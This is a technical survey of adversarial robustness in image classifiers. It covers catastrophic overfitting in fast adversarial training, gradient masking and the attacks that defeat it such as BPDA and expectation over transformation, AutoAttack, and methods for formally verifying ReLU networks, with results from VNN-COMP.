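The weak attack is FGSM repeated for 20 steps, and the strongest tries every wrong class as a target. Adversarial training had the highest accuracy under the weak attack but lost 8 points under the strongest, while the network trained for local linearity lost 3. CURE also lost 3 points, so its lower accuracy is probably due to less robustness rather than more gradient masking. On ImageNet, training for local linearity was five times faster than adversarial training and reached 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, measured on 1,000 images.

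Later results weaken the case for local linearity as a complete remedy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists the accuracy of 19 earlier fast training methods under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GradAlign averaged 47.99%. ELLE, a cheaper regulariser for local linearity, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. A method by Kim, Lee and Lee that modifies the training attack averaged 38.33%, only one point more than plain FGSM training with the best checkpoint kept.

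### Catching the collapse during training

Pan also recorded the collapse in finer detail by saving a network's weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. Under PGD with only three small steps, accuracy rose to 86%, so anyone monitoring training with that weaker attack would have seen an improvement.

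Pan measured the network along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value. The robust solution and the degenerate one that Tramèr and colleagues described are thus connected by a path on which the training loss hardly changes, so minimising that loss does almost nothing to move the weights back along it.

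The cosine between the two attacks declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD fell. This decline gives a short warning, but measurements made once per epoch miss it. Images with the smallest margins lost their robustness first, and they did so in a similar order when Pan repeated the training.

Pan's remedy is to test ten-step PGD accuracy after every epoch and, if it has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, to replace the weights with their running average. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came an epoch later, when the running average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

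Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. Average accuracy with the reset was 50.45%, compared with 50.10% for the best earlier fast method and 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, which takes about twice as long. Only one of the four runs needed a reset, and four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights.

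Other recent work describes the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a hidden trigger pattern. Both accounts may be compatible with weight drift, since they describe what the network computes, while Pan's describes how the weights reach that state. *SORA* (2026) lists random starts, regularisers and adaptive step sizes among the main remedies.

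Pan's reset relies on PGD to detect the collapse. In one collapsed run without the reset, PGD accuracy on the validation images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, and Pan knew of no validation measurement that could detect this.

### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

PGD can mislead in the same way during TRADES training, which uses ten attack steps. As with the MNIST network that learned thresholds, training against several steps does not rule out masking. TRADES minimises

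L(x) + β · max KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

where p is the list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. A larger β gives more weight to stability. The attack cannot usefully start at x itself, because the divergence has its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in their random seed. One had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. The second network was less robust but had higher PGD accuracy, so selecting checkpoints by PGD accuracy will tend to favour networks with masked gradients. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.15% on its own.

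Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. With a batch size of 256, this happened in all ten runs at β = 1, in seven of ten at β = 3 and in none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. It was rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at higher values of β. The low scores are therefore a risk of particular settings and do not contradict the good result for TRADES in Qin and colleagues' comparison.

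In unstable runs, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Li and colleagues infer that the network had overfitted to the training attack. The network produces both terms of the attack's divergence, so training can reduce that divergence by making the attack fail, much as can happen in FGSM training.

To detect this without running AutoAttack after every epoch, they used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If an attack that started at x has stopped at x′, where the loss gradient is g′, then

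FOSC = ε · (ℓ1 norm of g′) − g′·(x′ − x)

FOSC uses the first-order approximation at x′ to estimate how much more loss the attack could gain elsewhere in the budget. A high value means the attack stopped before it had converged. In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while PGD accuracy fluctuated only slightly.

When FOSC passed a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in the next ten batches. The noise caused a large weight update, which usually ended the masking. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% achieved by runs that had been stable from the start. Some unstable runs also recovered without the noise.

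Evaluators now also use FOSC outside training. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a testing tool that screens networks with FOSC before running attacks that need more compute, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. That figure does not measure how many networks with masked gradients passed the screen. FOSC cannot detect an attack that is stuck on a flat piece, because both of its terms contain the gradient at the point where the attack stopped. At (0.4, 0.5) in the two-input network, PGD does not move, and both g′ and FOSC are zero. FOSC is also zero when an attack has found the worst point in the budget.

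## Nine defences re-examined in 2018, and how masking is detected now

Networks can learn to mask their gradients during training, as happened when single-step training collapsed. Designers can also build masking into a defence, often without meaning to. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) called the second case "obfuscated gradients" and found it in seven of nine defences that one conference had just accepted.

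### The nine defences

Athalye and colleagues examined defences accepted at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, whose designers claimed they could withstand a white-box attacker, meaning one who knows the network's weights. They left out two defences with proofs of robustness. One of the nine was designed to detect adversarial examples, not to resist them. Each attack kept to the threat model that the defence's designers had chosen.

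| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
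| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as fully broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not lower the robustness claimed for the last two.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or because the arithmetic breaks down, as it did in the saturated networks of 2017. Thermometer encoding has the first problem. It replaces each pixel value with a list of ones and zeros showing which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding is essentially Goodfellow's staircase without the ramps.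 Each entry in the list stays constant until the pixel crosses a threshold, so the true derivative is zero at almost every input. Of the three kinds, shattered gradients are the closest to a flat ReLU piece.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make a random choice every time they classify an image. One of the nine resized a 299-by-299 image to a random size below 331 and padded it at a random position to 331 by 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The gradient for one combination is correct for that combination, but it may be a poor guide to the others even when it is not zero.

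Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations before classifying. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, and the product can shrink towards zero or become too large to use. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move the image towards a more probable one nearby before classifying it. If a defence like this sends all nearby inputs to almost the same image, its derivative is close to zero, as on a flat piece of a ReLU network, even if it sends a slightly more distant input to a different image.

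### Putting a slope back

The reply to Goodfellow about CLEVER borrowed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) from this paper. The attacker runs the defended network unchanged but, when computing the gradient, replaces the useless derivative with that of a similar, smoother function. Each step is less accurate, so the attack often needs more steps. The smoother function should be used only in the backward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

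For thermometer encoding they replaced each jump at a threshold c with

min(max(x − c, 0), 1)

which has a slope of 1 once the pixel is above c. For the pixel at 0.66, the gradient is then the sum of the network's gradients for the six entries that are on. The designers' own attack had left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and BPDA left none. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80%. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The combined network had trained against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist the stronger one.

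Randomised defences need a different correction, expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker follows the average gradient over several random draws. The designers of random resizing reported that their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. An attacker does not need all 12,528 patterns, because a sample is enough to estimate the average.

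The third remedy is to search over different variables. If a purifier leaves images of a certain form unchanged, the attacker can write the image as h(z), where h produces only images of that form, and search over z without needing the purifier's derivative. Athalye and colleagues used this to find adversarial examples that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would not remove. The real version is imperfect and altered them, so they fell back on BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy may therefore come more from a flaw in the purifier than from its design.

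BPDA also works on networks that already have a derivative. In the two-input network, the hidden units receive −0.1 and −0.3 at (0.4, 0.5), so the gradient is zero. An attacker can keep the ReLUs in the forward pass but use the slope of softplus, 1/(1 + e^(−10t)), in the backward pass. The two units then have slopes of 0.27 and 0.05, and the margin's gradient becomes about (−4.4, −6.3). A single FGSM step at ε = 0.08 raises both inputs and reaches the adversarial example at (0.48, 0.58).

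Whether the attack succeeds depends on the replacement slope. If the attacker gives every inactive unit the same slope of 0.01, the two units' contributions to the x₁ gradient cancel, and the gradient is (0, −0.4). The attack then raises only x₂, to 0.58, where the inputs add up to 0.98 and the first unit is still off. Further steps do not help. The softplus slope succeeds because it gives more weight to the unit that is closer to switching on.

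### Five warning signs

Designing a special attack takes time, so Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an evaluation may have failed:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. The longer attack is strictly stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack, which sees only outputs, beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
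- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success. Such an attacker can replace the image with anything, so some adversarial example must be within reach.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. A working gradient attack should find errors that are common enough to hit by chance.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

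The second sign had appeared in the original tests of thermometer encoding. Examples made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

In an early draft, Athalye and colleagues wrote that every masking defence they knew of showed at least one of the signs. They dropped that sentence from the final version, where they say only that the signs may not characterise every case.

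### Networks that pass the checks

The 100-input network can pass almost all of these checks. At a budget of 0.08, FGSM and PGD fail equally often, and 100,000 random points have at most a 0.03% chance of including an error. At a budget of 0.5, about 4% of random starts land on the steep piece, so PGD with a few hundred restarts almost always succeeds. Its success rate therefore rises with the budget and reaches 100%. A black-box attack that estimates the slope from outputs at nearby points gets zero, like backpropagation. An example transferred from another network might expose the error, but only if that network's gradient raised nearly all the inputs.

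Gomes found trained networks that also largely pass. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except in the column for PGD without a limit. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates slopes by comparing outputs at random nearby points.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
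| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

Gradient clipping here limits the size of the weight updates during otherwise normal training. On the resulting network, many-step attacks are stronger than one-step attacks, PGD is stronger than SPSA, PGD with an unlimited budget always succeeds, and doubling the budget lowers accuracy under PGD from 11.5% to 4.0%. These results give no sign of masking, yet the network has no robustness under AutoAttack. Feature Scatter, a published defence, shows only faint signs of masking. SPSA is stronger than PGD by half a point, and doubling the budget lowers accuracy by 6 points, compared with 21.5 for the network trained on PGD examples. PGD overstates the robustness of Feature Scatter by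 at least 28.5 points.

Gomes therefore added a sixth check, which flags a network if its accuracy is much higher under a single-step attack than under the strongest attack available. All three suspect networks fail this check, but an undefended network would too. An ordinary WideResNet-28 kept 28% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

Because the checks mostly give yes-or-no answers, Gomes looked for a measure of how much masking occurs, which designers could monitor during training as they monitor validation accuracy for overfitting. One candidate is the average size of the loss gradient. In the masked networks, the loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell again along the gradient's direction, so Gomes expected masking to produce larger gradients. Gradient size alone cannot identify all masking, however, since a flat piece masks errors with a gradient of zero. Another candidate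 is the cosine between the gradient at the image and the change that PGD finds. Gomes reports that some of the proposed metrics measured the extent of masking with less computation than strong attacks require.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that strong evaluation would become routine. It runs four attacks and has no settings to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step sizes, and one uses the cross-entropy loss while the other uses the scale-free DLR loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that reaches the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the network's output scores.

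The first three attacks all use gradients, so a flat piece or a misleading slope can make all three fail. Square Attack is included for that case because it does not use gradients. It can cross a crease that cannot be detected from the gradient at the image, although it may need many tries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Athalye and colleagues had recommended this image-by-image scoring. If one attack fools half of the images and another fools the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can use both.

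AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Its four attacks are not tailored to any particular defence, so a design that defeats all four can earn a high score even if it is not robust.

### A front end that hides the classifier

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found such a design in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They froze a trained classifier and put a small denoising network in front of it. This front end has ordinary convolutions, batch normalisation and ReLUs, and a skip connection that carries the image past them. It has no rounding step and no randomness. They trained the front end on PGD examples for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶.

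They also tested sets of three classifiers from which the system picks one at random for every query. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| Attack | One classifier | One with front end | Random choice of three | Random choice of three with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 0% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 76% | 74% |
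| PGD that bypasses the front end | not tested | 0% | not tested | 3% |

The front end stops the gradient attack, and choosing a classifier at random stops Square Attack, which is a random search. Square Attack compares the results of successive trials, and this comparison is presumably unreliable when each trial may use a different classifier. The classifiers withstand both attacks only when the two defences are combined.

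Because the front end hardly changes the image, Boytsov and colleagues could bypass it. They took the gradient of the classifier alone, as in BPDA, and applied the resulting steps to the whole network. The attack's near-total success shows that the adversarial examples had existed all along.

With a single classifier, AutoAttack still gives the right answer because it includes Square Attack. Its gradient attacks alone left accuracy at 75%. When the classifier is chosen at random, AutoAttack prints a warning recommending a version for randomised networks, which contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack to that version and still measured 70% accuracy.

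The largest error came from three classifiers already given mild adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. With front ends and random choice, they kept 90.8% accuracy under this extended AutoAttack. Examples made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced accuracy to 18.2%. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the time scored 71.1%.

A function can stay very close to the identity and still have a very different slope. Suppose a front end adds to each pixel value a zigzag that rises by 0.001 over an interval of 0.0001 and falls back over the next. No pixel changes by more than 0.001, but the slope alternates between 11 and −9, so the gradient has the wrong sign for about half of the pixels. Training may have produced something similar, with ReLU creases in place of a regular zigzag. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and concluded that the cause was gradient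 masking.

Two of the five warning signs appeared: black-box attacks beat gradient attacks on single classifiers, and accuracy stayed above zero even when the perturbation budget allowed any image.

### When the exact gradient is the uninformative one

Designers have continued to build purifiers since PixelDefend. A recent type uses an energy function U, a network that gives low values to realistic images. The purifier repeats the following step 1,500 times, with fresh random noise z and a small constant η:

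x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · z

A white-box attacker who backpropagates through one step needs its derivative, which is

I − (η²/2) · H(x)

Here I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of U. The original energy network used leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0.05 for negative ones. Such a network is linear in each region, so H is zero almost everywhere. The derivative of every step is therefore the identity, and so is the product of all 1,500. But ∇U jumps at every crease, and these jumps determine where the purifier moves the image. The exact gradient omits the jumps, so it equals the BPDA gradient, which treats the purifier as the identity.

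In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) replaced the leaky ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape and retrained the energy network. H is then no longer zero, so the exact gradient carries information about the purifier. Storing all 1,500 steps for backpropagation would take too much memory, so they saved only the intermediate images and recomputed each step as needed. This roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant.

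On 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the smooth version's accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact-gradient attack. The original leaky version kept 53.50% under BPDA. An exact-gradient attack on that version would have had no additional gradient to use, so it should have given about the same accuracy. Because Du and colleagues retrained the network, the 6.08% figure does not measure the original defence, but the similar BPDA results make a similar weakness likely. Keeping the leaky ReLUs in the purifier and using the smooth curve's second derivative only in the backward pass could test this.

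The same experiments show that BPDA can overstate robustness. In 2018, treating the purifier as the identity reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. Against a purifier built from a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise in many steps, accuracy was 86.08% under BPDA but 41.76% when the attack used the exact gradient. That diffusion model uses SiLU, so its exact gradient does reflect the purification.

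### Masking in one kind of kernel machine

Masking can also occur outside conventional neural networks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that score an image by its similarity to each training image. These kernel machines usually lost accuracy more slowly than normally trained neural networks as the budget grew. Yadav and colleagues compared gradient attacks with SPSA to check for masking, and found it only in random-feature classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel, where SPSA reduced accuracy substantially more than the gradient attacks did.

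A random-feature classifier adds up many waves with random frequencies. The frequencies follow a normal distribution for the Gaussian kernel and a Cauchy distribution for the Laplacian kernel. The Cauchy distribution produces extreme values far more often: a standard Cauchy variable exceeds 10 in absolute value about 6% of the time, while a standard normal variable almost never does. A high-frequency wave has a steep slope but a limited height, so it can dominate the gradient at a point yet have little effect on how the score changes across the whole perturbation budget. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to these heavy tails. The gradient is large and misleading, so a test for small gradients would miss the problem. SPSA estimates the slope over a distance, which averages out much of the ripple.

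The check has a gap because all the attacks, including SPSA, used the cross-entropy. Where a saturated softmax makes that loss flat in 32-bit arithmetic, SPSA measures no differences either. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel machine trained with the cross-entropy kept 73.4% accuracy at a budget of 40/255, compared with 12.5% for one trained with squared error. The difference may well be real, but an attack on the margin would test it better.

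### Ranking networks by the pattern of their gradients

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* proposes to rank networks without attacking them. Its metric, structural gradient alignment, takes one input gradient per image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and measures how well the edges in the resulting pattern match the edges in the image. Robust networks tend to be sensitive along the outlines of objects, while fragile ones tend to have scattered patterns.

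With ten unlabelled images per network, the metric ranked 83.72% of network pairs in the same order as attacks did, averaged over eight test conditions. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the gradient's entries, agreement fell to 62.08%, so the spatial pattern carries information. They present the metric as a first screening before attacks or proofs.

Masking could make the score misleading, because it uses only the gradient at the image. If that gradient is zero, there are no edges to compare and the overlap is zero. A network that is flat across the whole budget then gets the same score as one whose predicted class changes very close to the image. A front end like the one Boytsov and colleagues trained could also change a vulnerable classifier's score without changing its decisions. Keeping only the gradient's signs removes the effect of its scale but gives rounding errors the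 same weight as real slopes.

The reported agreement does not settle whether the metric works on networks that mask their gradients, since 35 of the 38 networks had adversarial training. The researchers ranked 14 classifiers with both PGD and AutoAttack, and the two attacks disagreed on only 3 of 91 pairs, which suggests that few of these classifiers masked their gradients. A fair test would add networks such as those trained with Feature Scatter and compare the metric with attacks that defeat the masking, because PGD alone would put such networks too high in the reference ranking.

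Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives another reason for caution. Durgule trained two small ReLU networks on PGD examples of clothing images, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2, and measured a different kind of alignment, the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the network trained at 0.2. Under attack at a budget of 0.2, the network with better-aligned gradients was far less robust, keeping 8.35% accuracy compared with 68.24% for the other.

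The comparison is less striking at a budget of 0.1, where Durgule measured the alignment and the two networks kept accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. All of these accuracies come from PGD, and poorly aligned gradients would also be expected if the second network had learned thresholds like those in Mądry's digit classifier. A gradient-free attack could show how much of the 68.24% reflects real robustness.

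## Networks trained to have wide linear regions, and proofs of stability

Attacks can find errors near an input, but ruling them out requires a proof. The region theorem gives a proof that takes little compute, but in normally trained networks the radius it covers is usually too small to be useful. Croce and colleagues therefore designed a training method that pushes the creases between linear regions away from the training images.

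### The maximum-margin regulariser

The method adds a penalty to the training loss. For a training image x, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

where γ_B and γ_D are target distances that the designer chooses. The d_B term is 1 when x lies on a crease, falls as the nearest crease moves away, and reaches zero at a distance of γ_B. The d_D term does the same for the decision boundary that the network would have if it were linear everywhere. Here d_D is negative if the network misclassifies x, so training moves the boundary to the other side of x instead of farther away on the wrong side.

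Suppose both targets are 0.1 in the two-input network. At (0.4, 0.5), d_D is infinite, so the d_D term is zero, while d_B is 0.05, so the d_B term is 0.5. If b is the first unit's threshold, then d_B = (b − 0.9)/2, and the penalty's derivative with respect to b is −5. Training therefore raises b from 1 to 1.1, where d_B reaches its target, and a penalty on the gradient could not cause this change.

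Moving only the nearest crease at each update would be slow. Croce and colleagues therefore start by averaging the penalty over several of the nearest creases and rival classes, and gradually include fewer of them during training.

### Provable distance and actual distance

To find out whether the d_B term matters, Croce and colleagues trained some networks with the full penalty and others with only the d_D term. For 1,000 test images, they then measured the average ℓ2 radius that a verifier by Wong and Kolter could prove, and the average size of the smallest change that Carlini and Wagner's attack found:

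| Data | Hidden layers | Full penalty: proven | Full penalty: attack | d_D term only: proven | d_D term only: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.15 |

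On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, dropping the d_B term from the ten-layer network reduced the proven radius from 0.68 to 0.13, but the attack needed almost the same change as before. The two networks may be equally robust, and differ only in how much the verifier can prove about them. The true distance could also have fallen without the attack detecting it, since without the term it is known only to lie between 0.13 and 1.15. With one hidden layer, dropping the term also reduced the proven radius, but the attack needed a larger change than before.

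Adversarial training can make a network robust without making its robustness provable. On an adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, attacks caused errors on 3.0% of images, but the verifiers could not prove any image safe. When Croce and colleagues combined adversarial training with their penalty, attacks caused errors on 3.6%, and the verifiers proved all the others safe. The network trained without the penalty may well be slightly more robust. Adversarial training does not always prevent proofs, since Wong, Rice and Kolter verified small MNIST networks trained this way.

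### Exact distances and their cost

If d_D is no larger than d_B, the region theorem gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. For networks with one hidden layer trained on traffic signs, the penalty raised the share of test images that meet this condition from 1.12% to 99.97%. With ten layers, the share rose from 0.14% to 94.86%. The share reached only about 10% on Fashion-MNIST and at most 0.20% on MNIST.

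This did not extend to convolutional networks, where the share was zero on MNIST and traffic signs and 0.09% on Fashion-MNIST, possibly because these networks have many more units and a single nearby crease can make d_B small. The penalty still made convolutional networks easier for other verifiers to check, as the MNIST result shows.

Exact distances also make it possible to check how accurately attacks estimate them. Croce and colleagues knew the exact distance for 12,596 of 12,630 test images on a traffic-sign network. Carlini and Wagner's attack overestimated it by at least 10% for 2,330 images, and by 235% in the worst case. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while computing the exact distances took 1,701 seconds.

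Clean error changed little for the networks in this ℓ2 comparison. It rose by at most 1.6 percentage points, and for the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer it fell from 12.27% to 11.15%. The increase was much larger on CIFAR-10, where training for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 raised the error from 24.63% to 34.61%, and training for an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 raised it from 23.31% to 40.92%.

### How a verifier covers a whole ball

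A verifier looks for the lowest margin in the ball. If that margin is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed. A complete verifier finds the exact minimum if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier calculates only a lower bound, which takes less time but may be negative even when the true minimum is positive.

Both kinds start by finding which hidden units cannot switch on or off within the ball, as Fast-Lip does. The verifier treats those units as linear. The difficulty comes from the uncertain units, whose input range includes zero.

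Consider the earlier network with a narrow steep strip:

m(x) = 1 − 20·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.89) + 20·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.91)

The network's margin never falls below 0.6, but at (0.4, 0.5) the region theorem guarantees stability only within a radius of 0.005. Under an ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.08, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.74 and 1.06. The unit with threshold 0.89 therefore receives a number t between −0.15 and 0.17, and the unit with threshold 0.91 receives one between −0.17 and 0.15, so either unit may be on or off.

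The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The 0.89 unit's output lies between 0 and 0.17, and the 0.91 unit's output lies between 0 and 0.15. The worst combination, 0.17 from the first and 0 from the second, gives a margin of 1 − 20 × 0.17 = −2.4, so the proof fails. That combination is impossible, because it requires x₁ + x₂ to be 1.06 for the first unit and at most 0.91 for the second.

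Straight lines give a better bound because they keep track of how each output depends on the input. Between −0.15 and 0.17, the graph of max(0, t) never rises above the line that joins its two ends:

max(0, t) ≤ 0.53 · (t + 0.15)

ReLU(t) also never falls below the line αt, for any α between 0 and 1. If we use the upper line for the 0.89 unit and a lower line for the 0.91 unit, the best choice of α (about 0.53) shows that the margin is at least −0.81. This bound is closer to the truth, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove that the classification is stable.

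The verifier can now split the problem according to the state of the 0.89 unit:

- If the unit is off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.89. The 0.91 unit is then off too, and the margin is 1.
- If the unit is on, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 0.89. The 0.91 unit may still be on or off, but its output is at least x₁ + x₂ − 0.91. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.6.

The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the margin, splits a unit if the bound is too low, and repeats. Splitting n uncertain units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, although good bounds settle many of them together.

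### Why the exact problem is hard

No known method avoids this growth for every network, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

To encode it, let an input of 1 mean true and 0 mean false. For the clause above, the unit

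max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable, two more units compute

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. It reaches zero only at an input that represents a solution. The inputs between 0 and 1 form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. The class is stable throughout this ball exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

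*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks built on a similar principle, with up to 100 variables. The designer knows in advance which puzzles have solutions, so the networks also reveal bugs in verifiers.

Trained networks can be much easier to verify than this worst case. Croce and colleagues ran an exact solver on 1,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, allowing 120 seconds per image. On convolutional networks trained with their penalty, the solver took between 35 and 79 minutes in total and settled at least 99.3% of the images. On the same design without the penalty, it took almost 2,000 minutes, the total time allowed for all 1,000 images, so it must have run out of time on nearly every one. The penalty helps because the solver does not need to split a unit whose crease lies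 outside the ball.

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. A unit that is always on passes its input t through unchanged, and for any constant c,

t = c + max(0, t − c) − max(0, c − t)

Replacing the stable unit with these two units doesn't change the network's outputs, or its gradients away from the new crease. But if t can equal c within the ball, the verifier now has two unstable units to handle. ReluSplitter, a tool included in the competition, makes networks harder to verify in this general way, by turning stable units into unstable ones without changing the function.

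### What verifiers can do in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, in which thirteen tools took part. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues). It optimises the slopes of lines like αt above and combines the resulting bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools were converging on this approach. The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

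The main track contained 3,373 problems with a combined time limit of 132 hours. Two image classifiers for CIFAR-100, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, had a limit of 100 seconds per image. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and its 18 problems had a combined limit of six hours. Some of those problems allowed changes to only one pixel, so network size alone is a poor measure of how difficult a proof is.

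α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems in the 2025 main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples, and the organisers found none of its results incorrect. SobolBox, which infers output bounds from samples much as CLEVER infers slopes, had 55 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its developer describes its claims of safety as high-confidence but unsound.

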